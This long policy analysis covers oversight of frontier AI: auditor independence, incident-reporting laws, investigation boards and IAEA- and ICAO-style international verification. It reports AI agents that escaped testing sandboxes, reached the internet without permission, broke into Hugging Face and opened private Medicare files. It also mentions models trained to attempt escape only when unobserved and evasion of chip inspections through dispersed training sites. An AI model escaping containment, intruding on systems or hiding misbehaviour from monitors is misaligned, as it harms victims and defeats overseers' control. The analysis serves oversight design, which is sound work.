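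On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded third-party evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed his company to them whether or not others followed. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. Both companies signed the White House accord 17 days later, but signing it doesn't fulfil the pledge, because an external auditor, unlike an embedded evaluator, may visit only occasionally. Outsiders can judge whether each company has kept its word only if it names the evaluator, gives a start date, and publishes which systems the evaluator can see and what the evaluator may say publicly.

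An evaluator on the premises can follow up early warnings, as a resident nuclear inspector can. But people who share an office with a team for a year tend to start seeing its problems the way the team does. Embedded evaluators are also in a weaker position than nuclear inspectors, because a company that invited them can ask them to leave.

### When the developer picks and pays

The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law let developers choose their compliance auditors. Under both laws, neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and fees may not depend on the result. California allows IVOs to charge the companies they assess reasonable market rates. These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but auditors still have the ordinary incentive to keep their clients. If a client pays $5 million a year and would probably stay another six years, a harsh report that raises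 the chance of losing it by 30 percentage points costs the auditor $9 million in expected fees.

The FRONTIER Act would use licensing to push IVOs the other way. An IVO would lose its licence if models it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to follow its advice. This gives IVOs a strong reason to write down their doubts. However, a serious failure may take years to appear, and an IVO could lose a client much sooner. The bill would also shield IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so a careless IVO would risk only its licence and reputation.

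A stronger remedy is for the regulator to assign auditors and pay them from a pool that all developers fund. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports a test of a version of this on factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors worked at randomly assigned plants, received a fixed fee from a central fund, and knew that others would recheck some of their measurements. They falsely reported plants as meeting pollution limits 80% less often than auditors under the usual system, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. A second auditor can also recheck a chimney's emissions far more easily than a judgement about an AI safeguard.

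With six developers and a fee of $5 million each, the pool would cost $30 million a year, and rechecking a tenth of the work might add $3 million. Political interference is a bigger problem than the expense, because an official who assigns auditors could send a hostile one to a company the president dislikes, or a lenient one to a friend. Drawing names at random from a list of qualified firms would largely prevent this, if the list were long enough.

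Rotating auditors is a milder remedy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which limits a large online platform to ten consecutive years with the same auditor. Ten years seems too long for AI, and four looks like a sensible compromise. If a new auditor needs two months to learn a developer's systems, changing auditors every year would use up 17% of the auditors' time, and changing every four years about 4%. Each change also means that more people learn the company's secrets.

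METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment for its risk assessments. It says it does accept model access and free usage from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The companies can withdraw these, so METR is not completely independent either, though it faces less pressure than a firm that needed their money to pay salaries.

### Too few qualified firms

ARI argues that a private market for independent assurance doesn't yet exist and will take time to develop. If six developers each needed a team of ten, and rotation required a quarter more in reserve, the country would need 75 specialists. Paying them $600,000 each, as in the earlier budget, would cost $45 million a year. Recruitment would be a harder problem than salaries, because many of the best candidates work for developers and would have to give up their shares.

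A shortage of IVOs could delay the FRONTIER Act's most important check for years. Developers would not have to retain an IVO until at least a year after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. The duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. If the first licence followed six months later, developers would have until about the end of February 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report might not arrive until August of that year.

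For this reason, ARI wants the government to supply the assurance itself at first and hand it over gradually if a healthy market develops. The resident teams and central testing staff in the earlier budget would cost about $65 million a year, more than six times what CAISSI now receives. Government assurance would also depend on the White House, which is a drawback after CAISSI's troubles in 2026, but it still seems better than waiting until 2029.

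Smaller measures could bring in more firms. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment while remaining responsible for the whole, so a specialist laboratory could test for biological risks without becoming a full auditor. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs and how independent they were. A shared standard would also help new firms learn what to do. METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

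### Redacted reports

Developers have good reasons to remove some details from a published audit, since attackers would read it. But the permitted reasons are very broad. The FRONTIER Act would let a company redact anything that protects its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which are what the auditor is there to examine. In Illinois, the attorney general is entitled to see only the redacted report, and so might have to enforce the law using a document the company has edited.

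The FRONTIER Act is better on this point, at least for IVOs. The under secretary and the US attorney general could see the full assessment on request. They or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review of an excessive redaction, which the under secretary would have to complete within 30 days. Journalists and researchers could not request a review, and the bill would exempt the assessments from freedom-of-information requests. The text is unclear about compliance audits, because one clause gives the under secretary a redacted report and another appears to require an unredacted copy.

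Reviews take officials' time, and every extra reader of the full report increases the risk of a leak. A simpler remedy would be a short summary that the developer can't redact, giving the auditor's overall opinion, the number of serious failures, how many the company has fixed, and whether it refused any access. "Two serious failures, one of them fixed" would help an attacker very little. Some companies would object that even this could damage their reputation, but a reader has no other way to tell a good report from a bad one.

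### Findings that nobody has to act on

In Illinois, a developer could receive a damning audit, publish it within 30 days, and change nothing the auditor criticised. The attorney general could sue if the findings revealed a violation of the law, but not because the safeguards were poor. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would at least have to respond to their IVO's recommendations, but they could ignore its assessment of their response unless they were under an emergency order.

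The simplest remedy is to require developers to fix each serious finding by a deadline or explain publicly why not. This costs little and works reasonably well on companies that care about their reputation. A stronger version would let the regulator turn a finding into a binding instruction after a short appeal, much as the US aviation regulator can order repairs. An official would have to confirm each instruction, because a private audit firm shouldn't be able to give orders to its own clients or a competitor's. The regulator would also need enough engineers to judge whether findings are sound.

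Binding findings could also make auditors more cautious. If a criticism can stop a product, the developer will contest it, and an auditor who has to defend every sentence before a judge may leave out concerns they are unsure of. Those concerns are sometimes the most useful part of a report, as the warnings at OpenAI in May showed. Auditors could therefore list them separately, without penalties, and developers would only have to investigate each one and record what they found.

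## Reporting and investigating incidents

Between audits, an oversight body usually learns about an incident only if someone reports it. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but it almost certainly didn't cover this incident, because nobody was hurt.

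### Which events count

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
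- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has suffered harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft to California until it led to an injury, and by then it might be too late to find the copy. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same four definitions.

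The FRONTIER Act is much better here. The July text from the U.S. House drops the injury condition, so a developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt. But the bill doesn't define loss of control. In its post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the Canary Institute, which is preparing comments for the bill's sponsors, takes the phrase to cover any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox and wants Congress to write that into the bill. Under the strict definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible, the Medicare incident would probably not count.

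Leaving the definition of a reportable incident to a later rule is risky. Khan's paper on OpenAI's blueprint cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition four years after Congress passed it. A statute could instead list events that staff can recognise from logs, such as an agent entering another organisation's system without permission, and let the regulator add to the list.

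The European rules mainly concern harm, but they also cover cybersecurity breaches. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) notes in draft guidance on a separate duty for high-risk systems. The deadlines are in a code of practice, whose safety chapter Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted. Signing is voluntary, and developers may show compliance with the law in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code also does not set criteria for reporting, as Latham & Watkins notes in *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, so developers have some leeway over what they report.

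| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, under a binding duty to report | Bill, July text |
| Loss of control | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Only through its effects, such as a breach or a death | Yes, but undefined |
| Stolen weights | Only with death or injury | Only with death or injury | Yes, as a cybersecurity breach | Yes |
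| Clock starts | Discovery of the incident | Determination or reasonable belief | Awareness that the model was involved | Facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours |
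| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | Under secretary for AI security |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation per day |

Both state laws require any developer above the compute threshold to report incidents, but their fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that has spent billions on a model and sold nothing could fail to report an incident without being fined. The FRONTIER Act's fines would apply to any developer above the compute threshold.

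### Near misses and internal use

Incident reports under all three American texts cover whether the incident involved a model's internal use, so a developer can't leave out an escape just because no customer had access to the model. The European position is less clear for models that a company has not put on the EU market.

The break-in at Hugging Face is a good argument for including near misses in reporting rules. OpenAI staff saw agents reach the internet without permission in late May. On Canary's reading of the FRONTIER Act, the company would have had to report this by early June, more than five weeks before the break-in. A regulator could then have asked why the agents were looking for a way out, though an understaffed office might not have done so.

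If developers reported every near miss separately, the useful reports would be hard to find. If each of six developers had 20,000 alerts a year, the number in the earlier audit example, the regulator would receive about 330 a day, and most would be blocked attempts or false alarms. A sensible rule would require developers to report blocked attempts as monthly totals, to report within 72 hours when an agent leaves its sandbox, and to report within 24 hours when it enters somebody else's system.

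The totals would need careful interpretation. Canary points out that a developer can reduce escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by teaching it to try only when unobserved, and both would look like progress to outsiders. It also argues that current models are bad at hiding their misbehaviour, so reports are more informative now than they will be later. That seems plausible, and it's a reason to start collecting reports of near misses before the definitions are perfect.

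### When the clock starts

The table below shows what each deadline would have required in the Medicare case if the rule had covered it. The answer depends on when OpenAI learned of the incident, so the table gives the earliest and latest possible dates in August.

| Rule | Report due if OpenAI learned on 1 August | Report due if it learned on 31 August | Was 10 September in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
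| RAISE Act and FRONTIER Act, 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | No |
| EU code, 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 6 August | 5 September | No |
| SB 53, 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | Only if it learned on or after 26 August |

A report due on 4 August that arrived on 10 September would be 37 days late. The maximum fine would be $37 million under the FRONTIER Act, if a court treated the delay as one continuing violation, and $1 million for a first violation under either state law.

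None of these deadlines limits the longer delay, which is the time before a developer learns of an incident. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to learn of the incident, and a developer that took that long would still have complied with every rule in the table if it reported within an hour of learning.

A reporting deadline that runs from when a developer learns of an incident rewards poor detection. Suppose the same incident happens at two developers on 18 June, and each must report it within 72 hours of finding it. One has good monitoring, finds the incident the next day and must report it by 22 June. The other finds it after ten weeks and has until 30 August. Both have obeyed the law, but the second has spent less on monitoring and will look safer in any count of reports. If each has 20 incidents a year, and the first finds 90% of them while the second finds 10%, the first files 18 reports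 and the second files two.

A reporting deadline that ran from the time of the incident would not work. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 21 June, when OpenAI did not yet know that anything had happened. Anthropic found its own breaches by searching old records, and fining it for the delay could discourage other companies from doing the same.

The New York and federal wording helps a little, because managers can't delay the reporting deadline by declining to draw an obvious conclusion. It should also specify that a fact counts as known once any employee has seen it, since OpenAI's leaders did not understand what their staff had seen in May. Even with that change, a company could avoid the deadline by never checking its logs, because no employee would have seen the facts.

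The better remedy is to regulate detection separately. Developers would have to monitor their agents and keep the logs for a set time. Each report would give the date of the incident, the date of the first log entry that showed it, and the reason for any gap. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission already expects developers to track such information continuously, because it is often scattered or overwritten by the time a company becomes aware of an incident. A regulator could then fine a company for poor monitoring. If the company found an old incident through its own search and reported it promptly, the regulator could not fine it for the delay.

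### Who is told, and what happens to the report

In California, incident reports go to the state's emergency services agency, and in New York they go to a financial regulator. Both states can accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least roughly as strict, though New York would still require a copy of the report. The FRONTIER Act would displace the state rules on incident reporting, according to a summary of the July text from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A single federal recipient that forwards reports to the states would be simpler for everyone, provided it has staff on duty at weekends.

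None of the reporting clauses in the three American texts requires notice to the organisation whose systems the agent entered. In the Medicare case, the people running the portal most needed to know, because they could have changed passwords and checked which files the agent had opened. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may require a warning in some cases, but an AI law should still require one within 24 hours of the developer identifying the victim, even if the full report takes longer.

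The public would see very little, because both states exempt incident reports from their freedom-of-information laws and publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. California's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may include almost nothing about the break-ins of 2026 because of the injury condition. A short public notice within 30 days could give the developer's name, the type of incident and whether it affected outsiders, while revealing little to an attacker.

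Companies will also worry that a report will be used against them. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal doubts whether this will hold in practice. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act keeps a report out of a lawsuit. A fair compromise would bar courts from using a timely and truthful report as evidence of fault, but still let them use the underlying logs. The company would then gain nothing by staying silent, because the logs would be just as damaging without the report.

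Employees are a useful check on companies that don't report incidents. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who handle safety risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let staff raise concerns anonymously through an internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who raised the concern. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but Canary notes that the Act's July text dropped an earlier draft's protection for employees. Restoring that protection would cost the government very little.

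### What an investigation board would need

A report gives the company's own account. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would state the date of the incident, why it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and anything else the under secretary later required. Canary objects that the bill gives officials no power to follow up with subpoenas or demands for documents. Canary also says that the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue started in 2020, has collected roughly 1,600 incidents, and that apparently nobody with the power to ask further questions has investigated any of them.

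Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 would require developers to give testers and auditors the access they need to investigate serious incidents, according to MeriTalk. This would only partly make investigations independent, because an auditor that had approved a developer's safeguards would be investigating its own mistake, as would a regulator that had approved the model.

The United States has already tried a board like this for cybersecurity. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, copied the aviation model, and Canary credits the board's 2024 investigation of a break-in at Microsoft with finding the root causes. The board could not compel evidence, and it was created by executive order rather than by statute. In January 2025 the government dissolved it by memo while it was investigating an intrusion into American telecoms companies. Only Congress could abolish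 a statutory board, although a president could still dismiss its members.

To investigate an incident, an AI board would first need the evidence to be preserved. The law could require a developer, as soon as it has a reportable incident, to preserve the records that a good containment plan lists, including earlier saved versions of the model. The saved versions are a small part of the storage bill. If each version takes up 4 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, keeping 50 versions costs $4,000 a month.

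The board would also need the power to demand documents, question employees under oath and obtain records from cloud companies. It would need computers to rerun the agents in isolation, and staff who can interpret the results. The earlier budget for an oversight body included 20 investigators at $12 million a year, and Congress could fund them as a separate agency. If each inquiry takes six investigators four months, the 20 could run three at a time and complete about nine a year.

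### The Hugging Face inquiry as a test

The outside inquiry published in August 2026 shows that voluntary cooperation can produce findings quickly. No law required OpenAI to admit investigators, but the three it let in from METR and Redwood Research published their findings on the agents' behaviour within two months of the break-in. By comparison, a major air accident investigation often takes a year or more.

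The limits were also considerable. If the three of them had read all 1,300 or so transcripts by hand in six eight-hour days, they would have had less than seven minutes for each. An inquiry with six people for four months would have nearly 30 times as many person-days. More importantly, the agreed scope excluded how well the safeguards had worked, which is what other developers most need to know.

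A statutory board could have demanded the messages in which staff discussed the forbidden internet access in May, and asked the leaders who handled the 5 July incident what they had been told. It could have compared OpenAI's statement that the agents obtained only limited private data with Hugging Face's own logs. It could also have replayed the incident against the repaired sandbox, and tested earlier versions of the model to see whether a particular training stage had made the agents more likely to cheat.

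Employees might be less candid with a board that has these powers, and they would bring lawyers to interviews that three invited researchers could hold informally. The board would probably also be slower, though publishing the basic facts within 30 days and the analysis later would recover some of the speed. Canary notes that in July the public had to wait five days after Hugging Face's disclosure for OpenAI's account.

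### Objections to a board

An investigation board would hold transcripts that explain how agents broke into real systems, and possibly the weights of unreleased models. Spies would want both. The board could leave the weights in sealed storage at the developer and test the models there, but it would still need to publish a report. If it removes every detail that might help an attacker, its recommendations may be too vague for other developers to use. Giving those developers a fuller, confidential version is probably the best option.

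Investigators may also have too little to learn from. Aviation investigators can compare a crash with decades of similar flights, whereas an AI model may be obsolete before the board finishes its report. Serious incidents will be too few for statistics. A fall from four in one year to two in the next would be weak evidence of progress, because an unchanged average of four a year would still produce two or fewer about 24% of the time.

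This objection is weaker for the human causes of an incident. The next model will have different flaws, but with any model, people can set up a test environment wrongly or fail to get a warning to the right manager. Agents from several developers broke into outside organisations in 2026, so there were already incidents to compare. In a year with few incidents, the board could investigate near misses.

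Victims need to know what went wrong to sue for damages, so a board that investigates without assigning blame could seem to protect the developer instead of them. In aviation, victims can sue using other evidence, but this works less well for AI because nearly all the evidence is on the developer's computers and an outsider may not know what to ask for. An AI board should therefore publish a list of the records it examined and require the developer to keep them until the lawsuits are over. Courts could then order the developer to hand over these records, and only the board's conclusions and its interviews with staff would stay out of the case.

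## Setting up international oversight

A national investigation board can only compel people and companies within its own country. In the Medicare case, the files were in Australia, but the agent and its logs belonged to OpenAI, an American company, so Australian officials depended largely on what the company told them. Even an Australian regulator with excellent staff would have had the same problem.

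### Where national regulators fall short

Developers can also move some of their work to other countries. A company can't easily relocate a data centre with 100,000 chips, but it can rent chips in a country with looser rules and train its next model there. A regulator keeps some leverage as long as the company wants to sell in the regulator's market, which is how European law reaches American developers. The regulator has much less leverage over a model that the company uses only internally.

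The harder problem is that governments fear falling behind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This fear can defeat good intentions. Suppose each country that lets its developers skip safety checks adds 5 points of expected harm for everyone, and each that enforces checks adds 1. If just one country skips them, it gains a lead worth 6 points and its rival loses 6.

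| | B enforces checks | B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| **A enforces checks** | A −2, B −2 | A −12, B 0 |
| **A skips checks** | A 0, B −12 | A −10, B −10 |

Whatever B does, A is better off skipping the checks, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up at −10 when they could have had −2. If the lead were worth less than 4 points, each country would be better off enforcing the checks even if its rival didn't, because skipping them does it 4 points of additional harm. But governments that think they are in a decisive race will put the lead's value much higher.

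An agreement can get both countries to −2, but only if each can tell whether the other is keeping to it. Most proposals for checking compliance borrow from nuclear inspection or aviation.

### How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers has to declare its nuclear material and let the agency verify the declaration. Inspectors count and weigh items, analyse samples, put seals on containers and install cameras. For each plant they calculate:

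material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 150 kg and has 545 kg at the end, 5 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Accounting alone is too imprecise at a large plant, where a 1% error in measuring 8 tonnes of plutonium is 80 kg, enough for about ten bombs. The agency therefore also needs seals and cameras.

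The method also works only at places inspectors know about. In 1991 they discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access and the right to take environmental samples. Most countries have accepted it.

The IAEA has much less authority over safety. Its safety standards don't bind governments, and its safety experts normally visit by invitation. The main exception is a convention that the agency's members adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government had announced the accident only on 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radioactivity. The convention requires a country to notify others immediately, directly or through the IAEA, of an accident whose radiation may affect them, but not of a near miss. The notice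 has to give the time, place and nature of the accident.

The biggest limitation of the IAEA as a model for AI oversight is that its inspectors cannot enter every country by right. The five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept inspections only voluntarily and at facilities they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start with these two countries, which the IAEA has never been able to inspect the way it inspects Japan or Brazil.

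### How ICAO checks the checkers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards for matters such as pilots' licences and maintenance. National regulators apply these standards, and ICAO doesn't certify airlines or aircraft itself. A country that can't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its rules differ. Countries generally have to accept one another's certificates that meet the standards.

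The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a way to fix safety problems. ICAO publishes serious concerns but can't ground airlines.

Countries enforce ICAO's standards by restricting one another's flights. The US aviation regulator assesses foreign regulators against the standards, and in May 2021 it found that Mexico's regulator fell short. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones until September 2023. The European Union sometimes goes further and bars every airline that a particular country oversees. This works without an international enforcement body because airlines lose money when they can't fly to rich countries.

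### An international AI agency with a chip agreement

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would grow out of the existing network of government testing institutes, which would run evaluations together and develop common safeguards through the AI summits. Later, the agency would monitor whether countries complied and try out inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would both share the technology's benefits and police its risks. National regulators have had trouble doing both, but the conflict is milder for an agency that issues no licences. Poorer countries would also have little reason to join a body that only restricted them.

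Enforcement would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country could import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules for frontier models. Manufacturers would record each chip in a registry, and auditors would track changes of ownership and check chips at random. Belfield is fairly optimistic about this because so few companies make the necessary equipment. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, compared with 6 to 59 for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control.

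Chips work as a reward only if the United States is willing to sell them, and it already withholds its best chips from China for competitive reasons. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department also restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. To make Belfield's bargain credible, Washington would have to promise chips to a rival in exchange for good regulation, and so give up part of its current policy. The offer may also lose its value, because refusing to export American chips will no longer work as a punishment once Chinese chips are good enough. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said China had ordered few of the best Nvidia chips it may buy under licence because it is building its own, although he thought it was probably many years behind.

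### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023) propose an international organisation, based on the aviation model, that would certify jurisdictions rather than companies. It would check whether a country's rules and regulator met an agreed standard, and the regulator would oversee developers. Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop exporting chips to them.

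Under this division of labour, international auditors could examine a regulator's powers, staff and past decisions without seeing any developer's weights, which makes the plan easier for governments to accept but also easier to cheat. A government that wanted its leading company to win could write good laws, pass the audit and tell its inspectors to ignore that company's violations. Auditors would therefore need to check a sample of real cases, as they would when auditing a company.

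The United States would probably fail an honest audit today, because no federal agency has a general mandate to supervise frontier developers. Other countries would then have to decide whether to refuse American AI. Refusing Mexican airlines new routes had little effect on American travellers, but refusing American models would deprive European and Asian companies of tools they use every day. Import bans are also harder to enforce on AI than on aircraft, because a customs officer can't tell whether a model helped design a washing machine.

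The aviation model therefore puts strong pressure on small countries that might otherwise host a developer trying to escape oversight, but little on the countries where frontier developers are based. It is still useful because a developer would gain little by moving to a country nobody would buy from.

### OpenAI's proposal and the Baruch Plan

In May 2026 OpenAI backed a US-led global body that would include China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks, and coordinate policies on high-risk uses. Its reported functions do not include inspections or a power to stop a model, so the plan would restrict OpenAI little. It might still be a realistic start, because governments can agree on a benchmark without much trust in one another.

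American leadership is the doubtful part. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, according to research cited by Hatz. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other's weapons and wanted to stop other countries from getting them. China has so far preferred the UN. Sputnik's Chinese service reported that after the September summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. China would have less reason to refuse a jointly chaired body, but Congress might like it less.

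### Could inspectors find a secret training run?

Any agreement that limits training needs a way to notice a run that nobody declared. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days. A run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (3.1 × 10²¹) ≈ 32,000 chips

If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the run needs about 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes use. A project of this size is hard to hide because the chip makers know roughly who bought that many chips, the power company knows where the electricity went, and satellites can photograph the cooling equipment.

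Hiding gets much easier when the assumptions change. The table uses the earlier example, in which better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year.

| Situation | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| Same operations over 360 days | 8,000 | 11 MW |
| Same ability after two years of better methods | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Same ability after three years | 1,200 | 1.7 MW |
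| Same operations today, split among 40 sites, with a fifth of the work lost to slow connections | 40,000 in total, 1,000 per site | 1.4 MW per site |

A site that uses 1.4 megawatts looks like thousands of ordinary commercial data centres, so inspectors would have much less evidence to work with in inspections like those Belfield proposes.

Inspectors will probably be able to detect the newest models for longer, because developers tend to use efficiency gains to do larger training runs. Belfield cites an estimate that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of today's chips and about five gigawatts of power. Inspectors would be unlikely to miss a run that large, but they might well miss a smaller developer repeating what the leaders had done three years earlier. Verification can therefore probably delay the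 spread of a dangerous ability by a few years but not prevent it, and the delay is worthwhile if governments use it to strengthen their defences.

Speed matters for the same reason. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect 13 years after the IAEA was founded. If an AI treaty took only five years, and methods kept improving at the rate in the table, about 130 chips would be enough by the time inspections began to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today.

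Inspectors also have to work out what the chips they can see are doing, since the same data centre can train a model or serve customers. Belfield cites the idea of sending cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to solve its puzzle in time may be busy with an undeclared run, and the inspectors learn nothing else about its work.

Counting chips is simpler and fairly powerful. Suppose a country has registered two million advanced chips and secretly moves 32,000 of them to a hidden site. If auditors pick 200 serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing. If the country has moved only 1,200 chips, the auditors would have to check about 5,000 for similar confidence, which is tedious but possible. They need to give little notice, or the country could return the missing chips for the inspection. The count also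 misses any chip that was never registered, so it would be worth starting a registry years before a treaty that relies on it.

### Objections to copying the nuclear model

**Model weights are harder to account for than fissile material.** Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the IAEA's equation would show nothing missing. Hatz adds that AI is hard to detect and useful across the whole economy. Counting chips partly solves this problem, because chips are physical and few companies can make them. But running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so an international agency might control who can create a frontier model but would have much less control over who has a copy.

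**Inspections expose secrets.** An inspector who can check a training run could also learn how to repeat it. Governments have reason to worry, since American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing complex safety technology required close technical cooperation and a high degree of trust. The best ways to limit this exposure are puzzles and serial numbers, which reveal very little, and certification, which leaves the sensitive inspections to each country's own regulator. Neither approach works well for judging whether a model is safe, because that requires detailed access to the model. International inspectors should probably begin by checking how much computing a country uses and leave the judgement of safety to national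 bodies.

**Enforcement depends on the great powers.** In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. The agency took the case to the UN Security Council, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Enforcement would be harder for AI, because the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution against themselves. Supporters of inspection can answer that it gave other governments 14 years' warning about North Korea, even if they failed to use it. An AI agreement between two rivals could also rest on the threat that each will stop complying if the other does. This needs no court, but one mistaken accusation by the inspectors could end the agreement.

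Another objection is fairness. Hatz notes that a club of advanced countries controlling the inputs could divide the world into those that have powerful AI and those that don't, a complaint many governments already make about the nuclear treaty. Giving members secure access to models, or to computing for hospitals and universities, would help address this, but it would cost money that the club has not yet offered.

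### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

The only such arrangement between the two leading AI powers is much more modest. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September 2026. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 25 September, the two governments announced a permanent dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote AI, and Washington expected the next exchange "by November" while Beijing expected it "in November".

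Seven weeks later, the channel was still unfinished. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported a speech in which Bessent said the two countries were setting up a direct channel so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents. He also expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) also reported on 12 November that the governments were still developing the channel.

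Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. This would be an important commitment, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. In his public remarks, Xi called more generally for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

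The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether the meeting took place or what the participants decided. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese magazine Caixin that the talks next cover what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a good subject, because two countries can compare their release requirements without revealing how any model works.

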